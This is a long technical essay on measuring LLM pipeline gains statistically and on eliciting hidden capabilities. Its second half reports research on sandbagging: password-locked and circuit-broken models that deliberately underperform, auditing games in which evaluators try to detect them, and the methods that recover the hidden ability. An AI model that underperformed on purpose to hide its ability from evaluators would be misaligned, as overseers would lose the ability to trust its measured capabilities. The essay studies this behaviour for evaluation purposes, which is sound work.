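The exact McNemar test uses only the 32 questions whose marks changed. If the critique step made no difference overall, each change would be as likely to fix an answer as to spoil it. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 in 32 fair coin tosses is 5.0%, so the p-value is 0.05. This is modest evidence of a gain and gives very little information about its size. The size matters because a gain of 11 points might justify two extra calls per question, but a gain of half a point probably wouldn't.

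The same six-point gain would be weaker evidence if more answers had changed. With 52 answers fixed and 40 spoiled, the interval would again be −3.4 to 15.4 points. Evaluators should therefore publish both counts along with the two scores.

Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. The standard error then has to be calculated with the questions grouped by passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that grouping them tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these paired and grouped calculations on the output of common evaluation software.

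### Repeating the runs

If the evaluator ran both pipelines again, the counts would change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the randomness in a model's answers *prediction noise* and the randomness in which questions are on the test *data noise*. Repeated runs average out the prediction noise. Pairing the results by question removes part of the data noise, and more questions reduce the rest.

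Prediction noise can be very large on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each. On the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, scores varied by up to 15 points from run to run. (The paper calls this a standard deviation, but it is probably the full spread, because a standard deviation much above 9 points is hardly possible with 30 questions.) The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over repeated runs, they found no significant improvement over the model that OpenRS started from. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, did keep its gain, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 compared with the starting model's 28.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten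 runs on benchmarks this small.

Agents' scores also vary between runs on larger tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score for a single set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Researchers often report gains of two or three points as progress, but many of those gains could be noise.

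Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't eliminate variation between runs. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was still above 1.5 points, and according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025) most providers don't let users fix the random seed. A lower temperature can also change the average score. Miller describes true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to 1. The model averages 67% with normal sampling but 75% at temperature 0, because it then always gives its likelier answer. It is better to choose a temperature that suits the purpose of the evaluation and average over several runs.

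Miller also shows how to plan the number of runs. With 198 questions and one run, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a 13.2-point difference between two models. Ten runs reduce the detectable difference to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6, because the data noise remains. These figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success on each question. The correlation is usually higher for two pipelines around the same model, so comparing them requires fewer questions. In the critique example, the detectable gain is about 8 points with one run. If the true gain is 6 points, repeating the experiment on new questions would produce a significant result only a little more than half the time.

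If each pipeline is run five times on 200 questions, the evaluator should average the five marks for each question under each pipeline before taking the differences. Treating the runs as 1,000 separate questions will make the interval too narrow.

A paired test also doesn't account for anything that affects a whole run, such as an overloaded server that makes many tasks time out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value from one run of each system can't establish that the methods differ. This is a little too strict for simple question answering, where each reply is sampled separately, but good advice for agents that share servers.

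*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that adding more questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt wording, grader and temperature. If the critique step helps with one wording of the critique prompt but not with two others, the evaluator has learned mostly about that wording rather than about self-critique.

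*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model as if they came from different models. An evaluator can check the whole procedure with little extra work by doing the same with two runs of the old pipeline. A clearly significant difference between the runs would point to a fault in the software or the statistics.

### Choosing the best of many variants

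Evaluators usually try more than one change. If they test ten new pipelines that perform the same as the old one, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The Holm correction allows for this by ranking the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/10, or 0.005, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. If the critique step were one of ten variants, its p-value of 0.05 would be far too high.

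Picking the winner also exaggerates its score. Suppose ten pipelines would each average 60% in the long run, and the evaluator runs each one on its own set of 200 questions. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

$$1.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.053$$

The winner will therefore score about 65%, even though it is no better than the other nine. The exaggeration is smaller if all ten answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions helps them all equally. If each pair disagrees on about 32 of the 200 questions, as in the critique example, the winner's score will be about 3 points too high.

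This is why both the winner and the old pipeline need a final run on the test set. The government agency's pipeline, the best of 11, unsurprisingly fell from 50% in tuning to 45% on the test set. But if an evaluator goes back to tuning after seeing the test result, the test set becomes another development set.

Searching through configurations for a preferred answer can distort results far more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues, which examined research that uses language models to label data. It found that deliberately picking the right configuration could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

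### Misread answers

Many scorers search the reply for a pattern such as "Final answer:" and compare what follows with the target. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 36 open-weight models and 15 benchmarks, using as a reference a language model that agreed with human verdicts 97.5% of the time.

Llama-3 70B gave its answer in the wrong format on more than 60% of open-ended mathematics questions, and its pattern-based score was 30 points too low. Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points on multiple-choice questions and fell 18 places in the ranking, even though the scorer found an answer in nearly all its replies. Almost all of that loss came from comparing the answers with the target, so a low rate of unreadable answers doesn't prove that the scorer works.

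These errors can change which model appears better. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, but human grading reversed the order.

A scorer can also extract an answer from a reply that doesn't give one. According to *ABCD* (2026), if the standard scoring code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, can't find an explicit answer, it takes the last stand-alone letter from A to J. That range includes "I", so the code could score a reply that ends with "I am not sure" as option I.

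*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a bug of this kind. Two agent frameworks, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, appeared to differ by 48 points on a set of factual questions. CrewAI's replies were usually a single letter, while those from the Agents SDK averaged 765 characters and often began with words like "I can determine that". The scorer had extracted the "I" as the answer. When Gringras restricted the scorer to letters that were valid answer options, the gap fell to 15 points.

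Step-by-step reasoning creates more chances to misread an answer, since a model may propose one answer and settle on another. Llama 4 scored 76.7% on one benchmark when Gringras took the first marked answer in each reply and 93.0% when he took the last. A model may also reason well but never write the line that the scorer extracts. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one model trained to reason in Greek did this in 70% of cases, and training it on the answer format cut the rate to 26%. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that a common scorer parses numbers using English decimal points, so it can misread a correct French or German answer.

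If one pipeline produces more unreadable answers or much longer replies than the other, the evaluator should suspect a scoring error. To check, the evaluator can save every reply and mark them all again with a different scorer. A few misread answers can remove a gain. Suppose that six of the 22 answers the critique step "fixed" were right from the start but in a layout the scorer couldn't read. The true counts are 16 fixed and 10 spoiled, and the gain falls from 6 points to 3, with a 95% interval of −2 to 8.

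### A scaffold that lost the answer options

A scaffold can also change the question. The main experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored runs. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of social bias (BBQ), belief in common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

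The models gave a safe or correct answer 75.9% of the time when called directly. A ReAct loop and a scaffold with a critic each scored about 0.8 points lower. These differences were statistically significant because there were so many runs, but both intervals fell within the ±2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. The third scaffold, *map-reduce*, scored 7.3 points lower than direct calls (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

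In map-reduce, one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results. The first call usually left the answer options out of the sub-questions. Gringras logged 423 sub-question prompts and found option markers in only 8, although half of the original questions had them. The final call still received the whole question, but it had to choose among the options using answers from calls that usually hadn't received them.

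To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every sub-question prompt, with a note to consider them. The table shows how many of the same 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions each model got right.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
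| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The missing options were probably a large part of the problem, though the added note may also have helped.

Map-reduce also makes a model write more, so longer reasoning might have caused the loss. As a control, Gringras gave five models a step-by-step instruction that left the question and its options intact. The test used 200 questions, half from TruthfulQA and the rest from BBQ and a set of facts about AI. The table compares the effects of the instruction and map-reduce on these questions, in percentage points relative to direct answers.

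| Model | Step-by-step instruction | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +5.5 | −10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.5 | −13.5 |
| Llama 4 | +1.2 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.4 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.4 | −30.0 |

Longer reasoning alone didn't cause the loss. The step-by-step figures leave out a few unreadable answers, while the map-reduce figures cover all 200 questions, but this difference is far too small to explain the results.

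A company that used this map-reduce scaffold would get worse answers, so the 7.3-point difference isn't a scoring error. But it doesn't show that splitting up a task makes the model itself more biased or less truthful.

In a separate experiment, Gringras measured the effect of format without splitting up the questions. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

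| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on the three safety benchmarks were about 5 to 20 points higher in open-ended form, but the score on MMLU, the capability control, was lower. The MMLU part of the experiment had only 50 questions, and three of them referred to options that the open-ended version didn't include. Leaving those three out reduced the gap for direct calls from 8.8 points to 6.0.

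Gringras also graded the two formats differently, using a program for the multiple-choice answers and Gemini 3 Flash for the open-ended ones. Each difference in the table therefore combines the effects of the format and the grader, so we can't conclude from it that a model is safer in one format. The table also shows that an evaluator who changes the format and the grader along with the pipeline could see a large "gain" that the pipeline didn't cause.

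Averages across models can hide large effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opus had helped write the evaluation software, which might have given it an advantage. With Opus excluded, map-reduce still lowered the overall score by 5.6 points.

A gain that appears in only one question format suggests a format artefact, and so does a suspiciously round result. In another of Gringras's tests, the models chose the "unknown" option on BBQ 0% of the time, which looked like severe bias until he found that the software had left the answer options out of the prompt. Evaluators can check for such artefacts by printing the exact prompt for each call, then running the old pipeline with the new pipeline's answer format. Both pipelines should also allow the same amount of reasoning,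 unlike in the experiment by Stav and colleagues, where the drafts were bare answers.

### Graders that reward longer replies

When a language model grades the answers, a longer reply may get a better mark for the same content. *MARO* (2026) lists this among the known biases of such graders, along with favouring answers in certain positions and their own writing. It also cites a 2026 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which adding metadata to the grader's prompt changed the verdicts. A critique step is especially prone to these biases because revision can make an answer longer, and Inspect's defaults use the same model to write and grade the answer.

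If most of the gain comes from replies that got longer, the evaluator should strip each reply down to its final answer, remove any sign of which pipeline produced it and grade it again. For essays and other work without a short final answer, people can grade a random sample without knowing its source.

Gringras removed traces of the scaffold before grading. He also checked that the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies to the open-ended questions had almost the same average length. For the refusal benchmark, a second grader, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 94.7% of 3,451 sampled verdicts. This suggests that careless errors were rare, but the graders could still agree because both preferred long replies. *MARO* found no study that kept the answer fixed and varied only whether the grader could see the pipeline's intermediate steps. Until someone measures that effect, it is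 safer to hide the steps.

### Refusals that disappear

A scaffold can raise a score by reducing refusals, even when its prompts have no rule against refusing, such as the one in Inspect's default critique prompt. In Gringras's main experiment, GPT-5.2 refused 57.1% of harmless requests when called directly and 37.1% through a map-reduce scaffold. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe requests when called directly and 83.2% through map-reduce.

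Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is a poor way to count refusals. Gringras used this keyword method in an earlier version of the paper, then replaced it with a language-model grader. The two methods agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Four of five exploratory findings based on keywords were false, reversed or overstated. For example, DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests appeared to change by 14.2 points under the keyword method, but changed by 3.6 points in the opposite direction when measured with the grader.

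If the new pipeline has fewer refusals, the evaluator should recalculate the gain using only the questions that both pipelines answered. Suppose eight of the 22 answers that the critique step fixed had been refusals, and none of the 10 it spoiled involved a refusal. Without the refusals, the step corrected 14 answers and spoiled 10, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

### Leaked hints

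A pipeline can also give away the answer without oracle feedback. A template may copy a hint from a metadata field into the prompt, or someone may have left a solution file in the sandbox.

Parts of the question can have a similar effect if the pipeline draws attention to them. The sycophancy questions describe the user's politics and opinions, and map-reduce's sub-questions sometimes repeated these details. The models resisted the user's view 25.4% of the time when the details were repeated and 39.7% of the time when they weren't. The repetition may not have caused the difference, since those questions may have been harder to begin with, but the gap is a good reason to check the intermediate prompts as well as the first one.

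The evaluator can search each prompt for the target and check whether the gain is concentrated on questions where the target appears before the model has produced it. A stronger test is to run the pipeline on a copy of the dataset in which the targets, hints and stored solutions are all wrong. If nothing leaks, the model should give much the same answers as before and score very badly. If its answers move towards the wrong targets, the pipeline is leaking.

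### Replies that stop too early

A token limit can cut off a long reply before the model gives its answer. Gringras planned to allow 1,024 tokens for direct calls and 2,048 for scaffolds, but a configuration error set the limit to 1,024 for both. On the refusal benchmark, the final reply was at least 1,000 tokens in 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged runs and 2% of GPT-5.2's. A comparison between those two models could therefore partly reflect the limit.

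Unreadable answers can reverse a conclusion, as they did in Gemini's multiple-choice results. ReAct appeared to lower Gemini's score by 1.6 points, but the share of unreadable answers had risen from 1.0% to 3.4%. When Gringras left those answers out, ReAct raised the score by 0.6 points. Truncation probably caused some of them, because they were five times as common through a service that applied the 1,024-token limit as through the other two he used.

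Leaving out failures can be unfair too, so the evaluator should report both scores, as with the software defect in Starace's GAIA study.

Replies that stop mid-sentence or use exactly the maximum number of tokens were probably truncated. If one pipeline produces more of them, the evaluator should rerun both pipelines with twice the token limit on every question where either one hit the limit. Some answers will probably still be wrong, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer replies were more often wrong even when they were complete.

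### Checks to make before believing a gain

1. Before the comparison, write down which pipelines it covers, which score decides the result and the smallest gain that would justify the extra cost. Keep a count of every variant tried, including the ones that failed.

2. Print every prompt and reply for three questions. Each call should have the question, options and instructions it needs, and nothing from the answer key.

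3. Run the old pipeline twice and compare the runs with each other. If they differ by as much as the old and new pipelines do, the test needs more questions or more runs.

4. Read the replies to every question whose mark changed, or a random 50 if there are too many. Check the spoiled answers as carefully as the fixed ones. Correcting marks only among the fixed answers would bias the result against the new pipeline.

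5. For each pipeline, count the unreadable answers, refusals, truncated replies and crashed runs. If the counts differ noticeably, find the cause and repair it before going further.

6. Mark all the saved replies again with a second scorer that sees only the final answer and doesn't know which pipeline produced it.

7. Run the new pipeline on a copy of the dataset with wrong targets. Fifty questions are usually enough to expose a serious leak.

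8. Repeat both pipelines about five times, or at least ten if the test has only a few dozen questions. Average the marks for each question, then calculate the paired interval.

9. If there were several variants, apply the Holm correction. Then run the winner and the old pipeline on the test set, and accept that result even if it is disappointing.

10. Compare the new pipeline with repeated sampling or a higher reasoning setting at the same cost. If either does equally well, the new solver can go.

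## Testing whether the pipeline reaches hidden capability

A higher score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If a new pipeline leaves the score unchanged, the model may lack the ability, or the pipeline may have failed to bring it out. Researchers have therefore tested elicitation methods on models with a hidden ability of known size. Training such a model on a few correct examples often brought out more of the ability than prompting did, but it also raised the scores of some models that weren't hiding anything.

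### Why an unchanged score proves little

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers under the prompt in use. It possesses the ability if it would give good answers under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the ability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, it is reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because the model could look up words it had never learned.

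An evaluator can show that a model has an ability with one reasonable prompt that works, but showing that the model lacks it would mean ruling out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can try them all. If the government agency tries 11 configurations and none scores above 5%, a twelfth might still work. The 11 failures are good evidence that the ability is absent only if those configurations would probably have found it had it been there, and the failures alone can't show that.

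Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives no clear point at which to stop elicitation, because there is always some way to improve the score. An evaluator could put in more effort than an attacker would, but Google DeepMind considers this probably too conservative and leaves open how much effort is right.

### Trying the method on a model with a known ability

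A *password-locked model* underperforms unless its prompt contains a particular string. Anyone who knows the password can measure the model's full ability, then run a pipeline without the password and see how much of that ability it recovers:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{pipeline}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{unlocked}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{locked}}$ is the score without the password, $s_{\text{unlocked}}$ the score with it, and $s_{\text{pipeline}}$ the score with the pipeline but no password. Suppose a locked model solves 20% of the tasks without the password and 60% with it, and the agency's pipeline raises the first score to 32%. The pipeline has recovered 12 of the 40 missing percentage points, so $R$ is 30%. It missed most of an ability the model certainly had, so a low score from the same pipeline on an ordinary model would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

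An $R$ of 100% is encouraging but less conclusive, because other hidden abilities may be harder to reach. The agency should also run the pipeline on a similar model with no lock. If that model also gains 12 points, the pipeline may have improved both models without getting past the lock.

The password must not help with the task, or it would supply some of the ability it is supposed to uncover. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set this rule for their locked models and also required the password to raise the score by at least 10 points on at least one task, with a statistically significant McNemar test on 100 samples.

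### How many examples it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on correct answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred. They suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorise. (A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information.)

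In mathematics, training on examples from one group of topics worked as well as training on examples from all topics. We would expect this if the training brought out an ability the model already had. If the model had been learning mathematics from the examples, it should have improved most on the topics they covered.

The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability, however many examples they received. This is a problem when evaluating models that are better at a task than anyone who could write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think it also weakens a 2024 Anthropic evaluation that fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude model.

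Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good examples but a program can mark the answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors in code, as long as the locked model sometimes got answers right. It did much worse in mathematics with one locked model, which was right so rarely that there was little to reward.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

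In *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, which resist elicitation more strongly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both types, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever the evaluator can do it, and their results suggest that combining methods helps.

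A later retest makes that recommendation look less secure. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on four of the models from the Elicitation Game in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. In the table, scores are percentages, and LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

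| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Opening of the reply written for the model | Fine-tuning, LoRA | Fine-tuning, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 57.0 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4 | 50.3 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 60.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1 | 25.4 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning. On the circuit-broken base model, the two prompting methods differed by 34 points, so an evaluator who tried only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about prompting in general.

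Fine-tuning may have done badly partly because the researchers took their training examples from MMLU, whereas the locked models from the Elicitation Game were built around a different test, of hazardous knowledge. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model. An evaluator who trained the model only once could easily get an unrepresentative score.

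Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that had been told to underperform. The table shows the models' MMLU scores. The last column gives the scores under the researchers' own method, which trains a few parameters in selected parts of the model.

| Model | No elicitation | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning, LoRA | Selected parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
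| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 | 76.8 |

Examples in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 46 points and lowered Mistral's by 9. Mistral's score of 15.6% is well below the 25% or so that guessing would give on MMLU's four-option questions. A model that scores this low is probably using some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. Evaluators should treat a score far below chance as a sign of hidden ability or of a bug in the scorer.

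Activation steering can also work better than the Elicitation Game suggested. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set part of a locked model's internal state to the value it has when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models, compared with 90–103% for fine-tuning. It recovered 92–105% in three models specialised in programming, but only 39% on programming tasks in the general-purpose Qwen3-4B.

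This method needs a few cases in which the model answers honestly. Le and colleagues got theirs by supplying the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. A version that didn't rely on the password recovered only about 28%. The edit also had to match the cause of the underperformance. An edit fitted to a model that had been told to underperform recovered almost nothing when applied to one trained to underperform.

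On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves, no method, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. On the Elicitation Game's circuit-broken model, their method seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the choice of answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% counting only coherent answers. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could get from a model should therefore read some full replies, because a model can choose the right letter without being able to write a usable answer.

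### The auditing games

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest in which the evaluators didn't know. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, performed worse on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were benign. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

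In the first phase, the second team relied mainly on prompting and reading transcripts, and classified one of the five models correctly. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some of which had nothing to do with the tests, such as Bible verses. Many of these prompts raised the scores of benign models at least as much as those of the underperforming ones. Cedar, which was hiding ability on several tests, gained less from prompting than a small Llama model that was hiding nothing.

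In the second phase, the team could also train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned a model on a single transcript in which Claude Opus solved a task. After this training, Cedar did better than it had with its password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises and the only test where Oak underperformed. The method also worked on Oak when the researchers tried it after the contest.

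The same training also raised the scores of some benign models. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and the small Llama model gained 10 on part of a reasoning benchmark. By the end of the second phase, the team had classified only two of the five models correctly.

Oak's score on InterCode-CTF rose by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. $R$ would be about 270%, so most of the gain can't have come from removing the lock. The measured gains are probably also a little too high, because the team saved each model at several points during training and kept the version that gained most on the test itself. This exaggerates the result for the same reason as picking the best of ten pipelines.

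The benign gains will cause false alarms for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is hiding ability. But the government agency wants to know what attackers could get out of the model, so it can use the higher score whatever caused the earlier underperformance. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the task being tested to elicit their ability, instead of relying on detection.

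Training on examples from a different task doesn't always recover hidden capability. A single GPQA transcript raised Cedar's InterCode-CTF score by 17 points, but Oak, which underperformed only on InterCode-CTF, gained almost nothing there from training on other tasks. Training Cedar and Oak to stop refusing requests didn't help either model. The recommended training may also be hard to apply to current models. Perhaps nobody can write a perfect example of open-ended research, and fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's transcript could disrupt the way it reasons.

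### Why locked models may be too easy

Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. both warn that locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for other reasons. Most of the models Greenblatt et al. locked had first been trained to do well on the task, which may have made their good answers unusually easy to elicit. An ordinary model may have relevant knowledge that it has never used for the task, and a few examples might not be enough to bring it out.

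Small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover as models locked later. Both kinds eventually recovered, but the difference is evidence that the origin of the underperformance matters. The auditing games included only ten models, counting a practice round, and all four that underperformed came from the same Llama model. Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on models that underperform without being trained or told to.

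Locked models can be a poor test of prompting too. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect theirs against clever prompts, so a prompt that unlocks one may not reach a better-hidden ability. The agency could still use a locked model as a low-effort first check, though it would learn more if its pipeline failed than if it succeeded.

### A natural case: InterCode-CTF

Some models have seemed weak simply because the first evaluators didn't get much out of them. InterCode-CTF has 100 exercises at high-school level, and in each one the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, list the published results, including their own:

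| Evaluators | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| InterCode's creators, 2023 | 40 of 100 |
| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | 24 of 81 |
| EnIGMA, September 2024 | 72 of 100 |
| Turtayev and colleagues, December 2024 | 81 of 85 |

These results aren't directly comparable, because Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 exercises, mostly ones their agent couldn't attempt without internet access. If EnIGMA's 72 successes were all among the other 85 exercises, it would have scored 85% on them, 10 points below the 95% that Turtayev and colleagues achieved instead of 23.

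The evaluators also used different models. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 and InterCode's creators tested GPT-4, while Turtayev and colleagues got their best result with GPT-4o and o1-preview. Turtayev's team also ran newer models with a pipeline close to the original one, so we can check how much the change of model contributed. All results below are out of 85.

| Models | Pipeline | Attempts allowed | Solved |
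|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Old | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | Old | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | Old | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | Old | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview | Old | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | New | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview planning | New | 5 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with o1-preview planning | New | 5 | 71 |

With the old pipeline and one attempt, o1-preview solved only nine more exercises than GPT-4, and GPT-4o solved 14 fewer. Newer models alone therefore explain little of the rise. Extra attempts explain more, since they raised GPT-4o's total from 26 to 43. The new pipeline raised it to 79 with half as many attempts.

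Turtayev and colleagues conclude that earlier studies missed much of what the models could do. Their results support this well for GPT-4o, but less well for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, because the researchers report no results for either of those models with the new pipeline. GPT-4o may have been better at using the new tools than GPT-4 would have been.

Some of the models may also have seen the exercises in training. When Turtayev and colleagues asked their agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which the researchers saw as a sign that the exercises were easy. Excluding all nine, the final score would still be at least 72 of 76, or 95%. But this check catches only answers that the model can recall or guess directly, and the model might also have remembered published solutions that explain the method.

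*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, argues that many evaluations have underestimated models in this way and proposes contests where teams compete to get the best performance from AI. If a dozen motivated teams can't beat a low score, the agency has better reason to trust that score than if only its own staff had tried.

### Telling revealed ability from supplied ability

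A pipeline can also raise a score by giving the model an ability it lacked. The translation example suggests three ways to distinguish this from revealing an ability the model already had. The table shows the results we would expect if the instruction to imitate a translator revealed some French the model already knew, and the dictionary supplied French it didn't know.

| Test | Translator instruction | Dictionary in the prompt |
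|---|---|---|
| How much task information does the prompt add? | None | The translation of every word listed |
| Does the gain carry over to new words? | Yes | Only to words in the dictionary |
| Does a model that knows little French gain as much? | No | Yes, or more |

The evaluator compares every prompt, tool and stored file in the new pipeline with the old one to see what information each adds. In the agency's evaluation, the instruction "read the code, form a guess and test it" adds almost no information about a particular application, but a note naming the file that contains the flaw gives away much of the answer. Fixing what METR calls a spurious failure, such as missing instructions, does not give the model new ability, because it should have had the instructions anyway.

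Many additions fall in between. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent that raised the number of InterCode-CTF exercises solved from 39 to 73. The agent used retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Some of that gain may come from knowledge in the documents, so the gain is weaker evidence of hidden ability than GPT-4o's improvement would be. The evaluator can test this by replacing the documents with documents of the same length on an unrelated subject. If the gain disappears, the content of the original documents contributed to it.

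Tic-tac-toe in the auditing games shows why new questions are important. After training on one winning game, most models, including benign ones, scored close to 100%. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen. An evaluator could test for this by changing the opponent's replies. If the score then fell back to its old level, the training had taught the model a sequence of moves rather than revealed an ability to play.

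For a benchmark, the new questions should be ones that nobody used to build the pipeline and that appeared after the model's training. *CTFusion* (2026) compared two hacking agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on an existing benchmark and in live competitions with new exercises. EnIGMA's success rate fell from 16.3% on the benchmark to 7.2% in the competitions, and D-CIPHER's fell from 12.6% to 5.3%. The live exercises may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorised the old ones. EnIGMA kept its relative advantage, which was about 29% on the benchmark and 36% in the competitions. Similarly, a new pipeline has to keep its advantage over the old one on new questions, even if both scores fall.

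A gain that carries over to new questions can still come from teaching the model something rather than from reaching a capability it already had. If a prompt explains long division to a model that has never learned it, the model may do better on every new division problem. New questions can rule out memorised answers, but the evaluator still has to check what the prompt explains.

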